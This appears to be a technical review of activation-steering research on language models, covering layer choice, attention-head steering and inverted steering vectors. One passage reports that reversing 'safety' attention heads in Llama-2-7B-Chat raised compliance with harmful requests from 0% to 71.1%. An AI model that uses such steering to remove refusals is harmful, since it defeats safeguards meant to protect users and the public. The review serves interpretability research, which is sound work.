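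Hundia and colleagues tested five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. They steered 22 layers with five coefficients each, or 110 runs per behaviour and model, and kept the best coefficient for each layer. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest $d'$ gave a median of 83% of the improvement found at the best layer. Trying the three layers with the highest $d'$ raised the median to 97% and took 15 runs. On free-form answers, trying three layers gave a median of 90% to 100%, depending on which tokens supplied the vectors.

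Some failures are not visible in the medians. For hallucination in Llama, steering the layer with the highest $d'$ raised the score from 0.36 to 0.48, while steering the best layer raised it to 0.80. The search also covered only layers 10 to 31, which left out the last ten of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers, where a concept might be easy to read but hard to steer.

Results from speech recognition are mixed on whether the layers with the highest probe accuracy are also the best layers to steer. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) tried to reduce recognition errors for groups of speakers with high error rates by steering towards groups with lower rates. For the speaker's sex in the model Whisper, probe accuracy and steering benefit had a rank correlation of 0.004 across layers. Probe accuracy peaked at layer 9 and steering benefit at layer 23. For age in the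 model HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the peaks were at layers 13 and 12. They tested 22 settings a second time, and none reduced the error rate by as much as 0.7 percentage points, so the rankings of layers by benefit may be noisy.

A probe can be a misleading check on steering. In one case, steering one layer of Wav2Vec2 from "male" towards "female" raised the share of male speakers that a probe at the next layer classified as female from 8.09% to 99.87%. By the last layer, the share was about the same as without steering, and the model made slightly more errors.

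### Prompt-boundary alignment

In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study rank-1 steering, which means adding a single vector. They rank layers by how closely the directions from different examples agree. They studied 20 concepts, such as humour, hedging and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, GPT-5 wrote five pairs of opposing instructions and 100 questions. Combining every instruction pair with every question gives $N = 500$ differences, each between a prompt that asks for the concept and one that asks for its absence or opposite.

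Let $\hat v_i$ be the $i$-th difference at the last prompt token of layer $\ell$, scaled to length 1. Prompt-boundary alignment is the average cosine similarity between all pairs:

$$A(\ell) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \hat v_i \cdot \hat v_j .$$

The alignment $A$ equals 1 if all the differences point the same way and is close to 0 if they are unrelated. It also determines how much the differences cancel when averaged. The squared length of the average of the $\hat v_i$ is $1/N + (1 - 1/N)A$, which is almost exactly $A$ when $N = 500$, so an alignment of 0.25 means that the average is half as long as the individual vectors.

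Robertson and colleagues use alignment only to choose layers. They take the steering vectors from the answer tokens, because these vectors steer better.

An automatic search for the best combination of layer and coefficient used earlier results to choose what to try next. In each of its 50 trials, the steered model answered 100 new questions, and another model gave the answers two scores from 0 to 100, one for how strongly they expressed the concept and one for how coherent they were. The utility is the average of the two scores. The speed of a search was measured by the number of trials it needed to reach 95% of the best utility it would find.

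Restricting the search to the 15 layers with the highest alignment lowered the average number of trials from 13.7 to 8.2, a reduction of 39.8%. The best utility changed by only 0.16 points on average. The reduction was larger in Llama-3.3-70B, at 42.7%, where 15 layers are less than a fifth of the model. Any restriction that keeps the good layers should speed up the search, so a fixed block of 15 middle layers would be a useful comparison.

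The restriction made steering noticeably worse for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points. For the Golden Gate Bridge in Gemma 2 2B, alignment is highest in early layers, but steering works best at layers 24 and 25, and the restricted search did 9.1 points worse. In such cases, alignment at the last prompt token often correlates weakly with alignment measured on the answers. When the correlation between the two across layers is below 0.2, Robertson and colleagues search the top 15 layers from both rankings. This reduced the number of failures from 8 to 4.

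### How much the best layer depends on the concept

These two main studies seem to disagree. Wang and colleagues conclude that the best steering layers lie in one stable band across models, between 48% and 74% of the way through the layers. Robertson and colleagues conclude that the best layer depends strongly on the concept and that testing every concept at the same layer is misleading. Their own best layers for the 20 concepts partly support both views:

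| Model | Where most best layers lie | Share of depth | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) | 14–19, for 15 concepts | 54–73% | 2, 24, 25 |
| Gemma 3 27B (62 layers) | 28–34, for 16 concepts | 45–55% | 37, 39, 42, 49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (80 layers) | 24–45, for 19 concepts | 30–56% | 5 |

In the two Gemma models, the best layer for most concepts is close to a single point a little past the middle. The best layer's strong dependence on the concept is clearer in Llama, where the best layers are spread over about a quarter of the model. Of the 20 best layers in Llama, 16 come before the band that Wang and colleagues proposed.

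The original evidence for that band was weak because it consisted of only three peaks, one of them in a model that barely responded to steering. Three peaks placed at random along a model's depth would fall within a range this narrow about 17% of the time.

Some exceptions don't reflect a real property of the concept. The layer 5 result in Llama and the layer 2 result in Gemma 2 2B are for a professional tone. Chat models already write this way by default, so many settings that leave the text nearly unchanged would probably score well. Each best layer was also chosen by a noisy search, and neighbouring layers may be almost as good.

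A sensible default is to start near the middle layer and search from there, using $d'$ or alignment to choose candidate layers. The best layer depends on the model at least as much as on the concept, as Davarmanesh and colleagues' enrichment scores also suggest.

### Concept granularity

Some concepts remain hard to steer even after a long search. Robertson and colleagues suspected that the right direction for these concepts changes from question to question, so that no single vector suits them all. To measure this, they computed the average similarity $\gamma$ between differences that share a question but come from different instruction pairs, and divided it by the overall alignment:

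$$G(\ell) = \frac{\gamma(\ell)}{A(\ell)}.$$

They call this ratio, averaged over layers, the concept's granularity. In an example with two questions and two instruction pairs, both difference vectors are (1, 0) for the first question and (0, 1) for the second. The two comparisons within a question give a cosine of 1, and the four between questions give 0. The average within questions is therefore $\gamma = 1$, the average over all six comparisons is $A = 1/3$, and their ratio is $G = 3$. The average vector is 45 degrees from each question's difference vector. If all four difference vectors were (1, 0), $G$ would be 1.

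Real values are much closer to 1, ranging from 0.73 to 1.30. They can be below 1 because comparisons within a question always use two different instruction pairs, while a fifth of the comparisons between questions use the same pair. If the wording of the instructions affects the direction more than the question does, those shared pairs raise $A$ above $\gamma$.

Across the 60 combinations of model and concept, granularity correlates with search cost (0.44) and with the best utility (−0.46), but it explains only about a fifth of the variance in each. Part of the correlation with utility may come from differences between the models, because Gemma 3 27B tends to have lower granularity and higher utility than the other two. Within that model, the rank correlation between granularity and the best utility is about −0.38, based on the listed scores.

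Some concepts depart far from the trend. In Gemma 3 27B, hallucination has the lowest granularity (0.73) and reaches a utility of 91.3, while references to media have the highest (1.18) and still reach 87.6. Apathy reaches only 74.2 despite a low granularity of 0.82. Prompting the model to be apathetic scores just 63.7 on average, so its low utility is probably due more to the difficulty of being both apathetic and coherent than to the vector.

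An analysis of variance supports the idea that the direction depends on context. On average, the question alone accounts for 42% of the variation in direction, the instruction pair alone for 16%, and the interaction between the two for the other 42%. Robertson and colleagues gave less weight to inconsistent instruction pairs, but this barely changed the vector or the results on the eight concepts they tested.

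### Directions that rotate between layers

The main experiments above compute a separate vector for each layer. A vector taken from one layer may not represent the same concept when added at another, because a concept's direction can change with depth.

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured how concept directions change across layers in 29 base models. He tested 17 concepts, including deception, urgency and sarcasm, with about 250 pairs of texts per concept. At each layer, he computed the mean-difference direction at the final token. He then divided the layers into regions, each containing one peak in the separation between the concept's two groups of texts, and compared the directions at the two ends of each region. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.285 and was below 0.5 in 91.5% of cases. The largest change between two neighbouring layers, measured as one minus the cosine,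 averaged 0.38, which corresponds to an angle of about 52 degrees.

Noise would also make two estimates of the same direction differ. To measure this effect, Henry split the text pairs in half and estimated the direction from each half at the peak layer. In seven models, the two estimates had a cosine of about 0.97. This baseline is probably too high, since estimates are noisier at the start of a region than at its peak, but noise is unlikely to explain a cosine as low as 0.285.

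If the cosine is 0.285, adding a steering vector of length 1 from the first layer of a region to the last layer's representation moves it only 0.285 along the concept's direction there. The rest of the vector, of length 0.96, is perpendicular to that direction and may damage the generated text. Henry also ignores the sign of each cosine, so a direction that reversed completely would count as unchanged, even though adding it would have the opposite effect.

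A concept's direction can rotate between layers even if the model keeps the old direction. Suppose the representations of texts with and without a concept differ by (1, 0) at layer 10, and later layers add (0, 3) to this difference. At layer 20 the difference is (1, 3), which has a cosine of only 0.32 with the old direction but still includes the original (1, 0). A vector added at layer 10 can also trigger the same later changes as the concept itself, in which case the later layers rotate the added vector too.

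This may help explain an apparent counterexample. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) took feature directions from layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B and got better results by adding them at layer 33. A vector added to the residual stream at layer 33 can still be there at layer 50, in the direction that layer 50 uses. Moving a vector from an early layer to a late one has no such advantage. The result needs some caution because the researchers chose layer 33 after seeing that it worked well.

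Henry tested whether the end of the rotation is the best point to take a vector from, by removing the concept's direction and measuring how much of the separation remained at the final layer. Removing it just after each region worked better than removing it at the peak in 69% of cases, but better than removing it at other layers of similar depth in only 53%, which is close to chance. The benefit therefore came from intervening later. These experiments also erase a concept instead of adding one, so they do not identify the best layer for steering.

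### Features that detect a concept and features that produce it

Sparse autoencoders also provide steering vectors, since each feature in their dictionary has its own direction. Researchers usually choose a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that this method tends to find input features, which detect a concept in the text, whereas steering needs output features, which make the model write about it.

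They scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Both scores start from the 20 tokens that the logit lens gives for the feature's direction. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also in this list. For the output score, Arad and colleagues amplify the feature while the model reads "In my experience," and find the listed token that now ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that token has rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens and probability $p$, the output score is roughly

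$$S_{\text{out}} \approx \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p .$$

Few features have both a high input score and a high output score. A layer 8 feature whose top token is "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 feature for "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it moderately makes the model describe a girl with messy hair.

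The two kinds of feature also occur at different depths, with high input scores in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third. Selecting features with high output scores still improved steering when Arad and colleagues looked only at later layers, so depth explains only part of the improvement. In those layers, the number of listed tokens per generated text rose from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4. This measure is biased towards the output score because both count the same 20 tokens.

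AxBench, a benchmark that also scores fluency and whether the text follows the instruction, is a fairer test:

| Features used, Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier AxBench result, no selection | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Repeated by Arad and colleagues, no selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the earlier AxBench result. Compared with their own repetition of that result, selection raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The average with selection also leaves out concepts whose features scored poorly, and those concepts may have been harder to steer by any method. Still, the general point has some support from *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), which found that choosing only the features with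 the strongest statistical link to a behaviour is not the best way to steer.

Both scores are low in the middle layers, which is where mean-difference vectors often steer best. The likely reason is that the output score measures an immediate rise in the probability of a few particular words. A feature for "hair" can produce such a rise, but joy, humour or hedging can appear in many different words over a whole answer. A middle-layer vector can promote such a concept through later layers without making any one word much more likely to come next.

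## Steering at different attention heads

Most of the steering experiments described so far changed the residual stream. Steering individual heads is more selective. Since heads can specialise, as concept and token heads do, a researcher can steer only those that seem to carry a concept. The researcher has to choose the heads and a vector for each one, including its sign.

### Inference-Time Intervention

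The best-known method comes from Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They wanted LLaMA-7B to answer truthfully on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. They gave the model each question with one of the benchmark's several true and false answers, and saved the output of all 1,024 heads at the last token, before $W_O$ expands it. They then trained a linear probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones. Many heads were at chance, while the best one, in layer 14, was 83.3% accurate. A single probe on all the heads together reached only 84.4%.

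To steer, they took the $K$ heads with the most accurate probes and changed the output $x$ of each one to

$$x + \alpha \sigma \theta .$$

Here $\theta$ is the head's mean-difference direction, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it. They chose $K = 48$ and $\alpha = 15$ and repeated the change for every token the model generated.

A model that always replied "I have no comment" would never write anything false, so the main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. In Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, the method raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1%. Li and colleagues also compared directions and choices of heads in LLaMA-7B, with the best coefficient for each:

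| Heads steered | Direction | True × informative |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 30.5% |
| Selected by probes | Random | 31.2% |
| Selected by probes | Probe weights | 34.8% |
| Selected by probes | Mean difference | 42.3% |
| All | Mean difference | 35.4% |

Steering along the probe's direction, which is fitted to separate true from false answers, worked much less well than steering along the mean difference. Selecting heads also helped, although in the Generative Causal Mediation experiments, heads chosen by probes did only somewhat better on average than random ones.

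The method adds the same vector to the residual stream at every steered token. For a layer with a set $S$ of selected heads, this vector is

$$\alpha \sum_{k \in S} \sigma_k W_O^k \theta_k .$$

Li and colleagues used this fact to build the steering permanently into a model's bias terms. The same fact means that the heads' contributions can cancel. If one head's vector pushes the output away from the concept, it reduces the other heads' effect, and this cannot be detected from probe accuracy.

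### Other ways to choose heads and directions

A linear probe may miss heads that encode a concept in a more complicated way. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, therefore trained a small autoencoder on each head. It compresses the head's output, cuts the result into eight pieces and replaces each piece with the nearest of 32 learned vectors, so every answer becomes a sequence $\kappa$ of eight code numbers. An extra training term pulls the codes of true answers together and pushes them away from those of false answers. Two small sequence models then learn which codes are typical of each group, and the score for an answer is

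$$r = \log p_{+}(\kappa) - \log p_{-}(\kappa).$$

Zhan and colleagues rank the heads by the AUC of $r$ on held-out answers. They steer the top 48 heads with ordinary mean-difference vectors and steer more strongly in heads with a higher AUC.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, these 48 heads hardly overlap with the 48 that linear probes select. The model chose the correct answer to 40.2% of TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions without steering, 24.5% with Inference-Time Intervention and 44.4% with REAL. Zhan and colleagues report an improvement of 81.5% over Inference-Time Intervention, but most of that difference arises because Inference-Time Intervention made the model less accurate than it was without steering. REAL improved on the unsteered model by 4.2 percentage points.

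A test on Llama-2-7B-Chat isolates the effect of which heads are steered. Without steering, the model's accuracy was 28.5%. Steering ten heads at equal strength raised it to 37.6% for heads selected using REAL and 31.4% for heads selected using linear probes. Steering all 1,024 heads lowered it to 17.8% for both methods, as expected, since both then steered the same heads.

Zhan and colleagues suspect that Inference-Time Intervention fails on newer models because groups of heads in these models share keys and values. This can't be the whole explanation, because REAL successfully adds the same kind of vector to heads in the same models. But REAL still ranks heads only by how well the concept can be detected in them, without testing which way a head's vector pushes the output.

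Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, need neither probes nor examples without the concept. They start from a concept vector $v$ in the residual stream, such as a sparse autoencoder feature, and compare it with what each head adds to the stream. The head's score is the average cosine similarity over a set $D^+$ of texts with the concept:

$$\frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{p \in D^+} \cos\big(a(p),\, v\big).$$

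One steering method multiplies the outputs of the top 3 to 10 heads by a number $s$ instead of adding a vector. In Gemma-2-2B-IT, reversing the output of five "French" heads ($s = -1$) reduced the share of French replies to French questions from 85.35% to 1.66%. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, reversing and enlarging the output of ten "safety" heads raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 71.1%.

Strengthening a concept worked less well. Large values of $s$ made models repeat words such as "safety". Moderately amplifying five "reasoning" heads raised accuracy on school maths problems from 84.6% to 85.4% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 54.4% to 56.7% in Gemma-7B. Su and colleagues computed the concept vector from 100 of the test questions (without their answers) and searched for the best $s$, so gains this small may partly reflect tuning.

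Multiplying a head's output $a$ by $s$ changes it by $(s-1)a$. If the output contains nothing about French in a given text, rescaling it cannot introduce French, so the method is better suited to removing a concept than to adding one. The cosine between a head's output and $v$ also ignores the output's length. With $v$ = (1, 0), a head that outputs (0.01, 0) scores 1 and a head that outputs (3, 4) scores 0.6, although the second adds 300 times as much along $v$.

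Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, went back to choosing heads by probe accuracy. They confirmed that many heads are near chance, and argue that steering these would only add noise. Their change is to give each selected head several directions instead of one:

1. Sort the head's outputs for positive examples into between two and six clusters, and its outputs for negative examples into the same number.
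2. Pair each negative cluster with one positive cluster. Each pair gives a direction from the negative centre to the positive centre. Of all possible pairings, keep the one whose directions agree best with one another.
3. While the model runs, choose one direction for the current input. One version takes the direction of the cluster nearest to the head's current output. The other, called min-perp, takes the direction with the smallest component perpendicular to that output.

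Across six models, min-perp raised the true × informative score by an average of 34.2% over no steering, compared with 16.2% for the older Inference-Time Intervention. More than half of min-perp's average gain comes from one model, Gemma-2-2B, where the score doubled from a low base of 0.279. Without that model, the average gains are about 20% for min-perp and 6% for Inference-Time Intervention. Min-perp did slightly worse than Inference-Time Intervention on Mistral 7B and Gemma-2-9B. A method that projects the residual stream instead of adding a vector did best on two of the six models.

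In Wang and colleagues' figures for Llama-2-7B, refusals fell from 36.5% to 30.6% of answers under Inference-Time Intervention, while uninformative answers of all kinds rose from 37.0% to 45.1%. This doesn't quite support their claim that a single direction tends to push chat models into refusing to answer. Min-perp reduced refusals much further, to 8.1%.

### Heads that detect a concept but suppress it

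Researchers who add a mean-difference vector to a head usually assume that a positive coefficient promotes the concept. Torop and colleagues tested this assumption one head at a time in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, using five concepts: corrigibility (accepting correction), wealth-seeking, myopia (preferring immediate rewards), refusal and truthfulness.

Their definition of an inverted steering vector has three parts. The first is that the vector must detect the concept well, which they measure by the AUC of the dot product between the vector and the head's output. For the other two, let $g(\alpha)$ be the average concept score of the model's answers when $\alpha$ times the vector is added to the head, over the range of coefficients that leave the answers intact. The inverted effect is

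$$E_{\text{inv}} = \max_{\alpha \le 0} g(\alpha) - \min_{\alpha \ge 0} g(\alpha),$$

and the regular effect $E_{\text{reg}}$ swaps the two ranges. The third measure is the Spearman correlation between $\alpha$ and $g(\alpha)$, which is 1 if the score always rises with the coefficient and −1 if it always falls. An inverted vector has a high AUC, a large inverted effect and a strongly negative correlation. A regular vector has a high AUC, a large regular effect and a strongly positive correlation.

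The correlation is needed because both effect sizes can be positive even when the vector has no consistent direction of effect. Both ranges include $\alpha = 0$, so neither effect can be negative. For example, if the score is 0.5 without steering and rises to 0.7 at both $\alpha = -10$ and $\alpha = 10$, then $E_{\text{inv}}$ and $E_{\text{reg}}$ are both 0.2.

In their main search, which used multiple-choice questions, Torop and colleagues computed each head's vector from the letters of the answers with and without the concept. They then steered every head whose AUC was above a threshold, usually 0.85, with 42 coefficients from −200 to 200. One head in Qwen detects wealth-seeking with an AUC of 0.97, yet increasing its coefficient always makes the model favour the wealth-seeking answer less in this range (a correlation of −1). The inverted effect is 0.5. They also found an inverted head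 for corrigibility in Llama 3.1 8B (AUC 0.95) and another in Ministral 8B (AUC 0.97).

For each combination of model and concept, the researchers selected the three inverted and three regular vectors with the largest effects, which gave 45 of each kind. They chose the vectors using one set of questions and measured their effects again on another. The 90 vectors show that inversion occurs for every combination tested, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is, because the search picked equal numbers of extreme cases of each kind.

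A count for Gemma gives a better idea of how common it is. It covers all the heads and layers above the AUC threshold, added up over the five concepts, and requires a correlation of at least 0.8 in either direction:

| Vectors in Gemma 3 12B | Tested | Effect at least 0.1 | Effect at least 0.3 | Effect at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, inverted | 529 | 85 | 42 | 21 |
| Heads, regular | 529 | 95 | 52 | 32 |
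| Layer outputs, inverted | 91 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer outputs, regular | 91 | 13 | 9 | 8 |

In this model, inverted vectors are almost as common as regular ones among heads that detect a concept well. By these thresholds, about two thirds of the heads have neither kind. The count comes from one model and from multiple-choice questions, so the proportions could differ for other models or question formats.

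Inverted vectors are much rarer and weaker in the residual stream than at attention heads. The stream's mean-difference vector includes contributions from many heads and MLPs, so the rest could easily outweigh a few inverted contributions. Heads with inverted vectors and heads with regular ones are at similar depths. In Gemma, at least 80% of the selected inverted vectors are in layers 20 to 24, and at least 80% of the regular ones are in layers 20 to 23.

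### The representation response

Testing every head by generating text takes a lot of compute, so Torop and colleagues looked for a sign of inversion inside the model. A positive coefficient always raises the concept score at the steered head, so they measured its effect on later heads that also detect the concept.

Let $b(q)$ be a later head's output at the last token of question $q$, and $\mu_b$ that head's own mean-difference vector. Let $b_\alpha(q)$ be its output when the earlier head is steered with coefficient $\alpha$. The first step is to average the change along $\mu_b$ over many questions and divide by the normal spread of the scores:

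$$\kappa_\alpha = \frac{\text{mean}_q\big[(b_\alpha(q) - b(q)) \cdot \mu_b\big]}{\text{SD}_q\big[b(q) \cdot \mu_b\big]}.$$

The second step is to fit a straight line to $\kappa_\alpha$ over a range of coefficients. Its slope is the representation response:

$$\Gamma = \frac{\text{Cov}(\alpha, \kappa_\alpha)}{\text{Var}(\alpha)}.$$

The third step is to average the slopes over all later heads that detect the concept well. Torop and colleagues call this average the spoof score, because steering imitates the concept's presence at the first head and may imitate its presence or absence at later heads.

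Suppose a researcher steers head A and measures a later head B with $\mu_B$ = (2, 0). For one question, B's output changes from (3, 1) to (2, 5) when $\alpha = 1$. The score falls from 6 to 4, a change of −2. The large change in the second coordinate doesn't count, because it is perpendicular to $\mu_B$. If the average over all questions is also −2 and the unsteered scores have a standard deviation of 4, then $\kappa_1$ = −0.5. Other coefficients might give:

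| Coefficient $\alpha$ | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in B's score | +3.2 | +2 | −2 | −4 |
| $\kappa_\alpha$ | +0.8 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

The coefficients average to zero, so the slope is the sum of the products $\alpha\kappa_\alpha$ divided by the sum of the squares $\alpha^2$, or −4.6/10 = −0.46. If two other later heads have slopes of −0.30 and 0.10, the spoof score is (−0.46 − 0.30 + 0.10)/3 = −0.22. The score is negative, so A's vector is probably inverted.

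Torop and colleagues take these measurements at the end of the question, before the model generates any text, so the changes can't come from words in a steered answer. They estimate that scoring 128 heads this way takes 2.6 hours on one GPU, while generating answers for every head and coefficient would take 127 hours.

The spoof score separates the 45 inverted vectors from the 45 regular ones with an AUC of 0.91. Classifying vectors with negative scores as inverted gives an accuracy of 82%. Among the 36 vectors with the strongest and most consistent effects, the AUC rises to 0.99. Accuracy on ordinary heads is probably below 82%, because all 90 vectors were selected for large effects.

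A negative spoof score does not explain why a head is inverted, and Torop and colleagues describe the pattern as a diagnostic that goes along with the head's effect. The calculation uses the later heads only as detectors, but some of them may be inverted too, so making the concept less visible in them could promote it in the output. Explaining the inversion would require tracing the steered head's output through the later heads and MLPs to the answer. Some inverted heads may respond to a concept by writing a signal that suppresses it, so adding more of their usual output would suppress it further.

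### Flipping the sign

A vector that reliably has the opposite effect is still useful because researchers can subtract it. Torop and colleagues modified Inference-Time Intervention to reverse the sign for every selected head with a negative spoof score. They tested the change on written answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Across three models, five concepts and two goals (promoting or suppressing the concept), the flips improved the result in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%.

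For refusal in Gemma, they also tried leaving out the apparently inverted heads instead of flipping them. Scores run from 1 to 4:

| Method | Promoting refusal | Suppressing refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 2.48 | 2.46 |
| Same, inverted heads left out | 2.73 | 2.26 |
| Same, inverted heads flipped | 3.18 | 2.15 |

The original method has almost no effect here in either direction, as expected if the regular and inverted heads cancel each other out. Leaving out the inverted heads removes their opposing effect, and flipping them adds their effect to that of the regular heads.

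The settings chosen by the search also support this. For four of the 15 combinations of model and concept, the best coefficient for promoting the concept with the original method was 0.25, the weakest available. The search never chose 0.25 with flips. The largest gain, 138% for corrigibility in Gemma, is one of these four cases, so it is measured against a method that was hardly steering.

The methods could also use different numbers of heads, which might favour one of them. When Torop and colleagues compared the methods with the same number of heads on the validation questions, flipping did better in 147 of 180 comparisons. The median difference was 0.211 when flipping did better and 0.051 when it did worse.

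All three failures were in Qwen, and Torop and colleagues do not explain them. For truthfulness, the original method raised the score from 0.83 to 0.91, but the version with flips raised it only to 0.86. For suppressing refusal, the original method lowered the score from 2.66 to 2.21, while the version with flips raised it to 2.72. Some of these flips were presumably mistakes. The result also depends on which later heads are used for the spoof score. Lowering their AUC threshold from 0.85 to 0.8 changed the refusal score with flips from 2.72 to 2.44.

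The same flips also helped Activation Transport, which learns one map that promotes a concept and another that suppresses it, rather than simply adding a vector. Torop and colleagues swapped the two maps at heads with a negative spoof score, and results improved in all six experiments. The inversion therefore doesn't seem to be limited to mean-difference vectors.

### Inputs on which a normal vector backfires

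A steering vector that has the intended effect on average can still have the opposite effect on particular inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, studied this in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, using 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions. They added mean-difference vectors to the residual stream at one layer, not to individual heads. For each question, they measured the logit difference between the answer that shows the behaviour and the other answer at seven steering coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line to the results. A negative slope means that steering has the opposite of its intended effect on that question, which happened for almost half of the questions in several datasets.

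Part of the reason is the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues randomised whether option A or option B showed the behaviour, so the vector should not have favoured either letter. Even so, the models were easier to steer when the desired answer had a particular letter, which varied by dataset. Whether the desired answer was "Yes" or "No" had a similar effect.

Suppose steering moves the logit difference by 1 towards the behaviour and by 2 towards option B. The total change towards the behaviour is +3 when B shows it and −1 when A does. The average is +1, so the vector appears to work, but it steers away from the behaviour on half of the questions. Reversing its sign would correct the direction on that half but make it wrong on the other, and the average would become −1.

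In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 36 datasets in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering backfired on about a third of all questions, and on 3% to 50% of those in individual datasets. Changing the prompts used to compute the vectors made little difference to how often steering backfired, although the resulting vectors could be very different, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07.

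Steering was less reliable when the differences between paired positive and negative training examples pointed in many directions, and when the two sets of examples overlapped along the steering vector. In a longer account of this research, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) concludes that one constant vector is too simple when the model does not represent a behaviour as a single direction.

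These warning signs would not identify an inverted head, because its vector separates the examples well by definition. The two problems can also occur together. Torop and colleagues define inversion by the average score over questions, so the vector could work as intended on some questions even when the average trend is perfectly reversed.

Flipping the sign of a head's steering vector corrects a vector that pushes the output the wrong way on average, but cannot correct one that does so only for some inputs. Choosing a direction for each input, as IDEEA does, could help with the second problem. But IDEEA's directions always run from a cluster of negative examples to a cluster of positive ones, so in an inverted head they could all push the output the wrong way.
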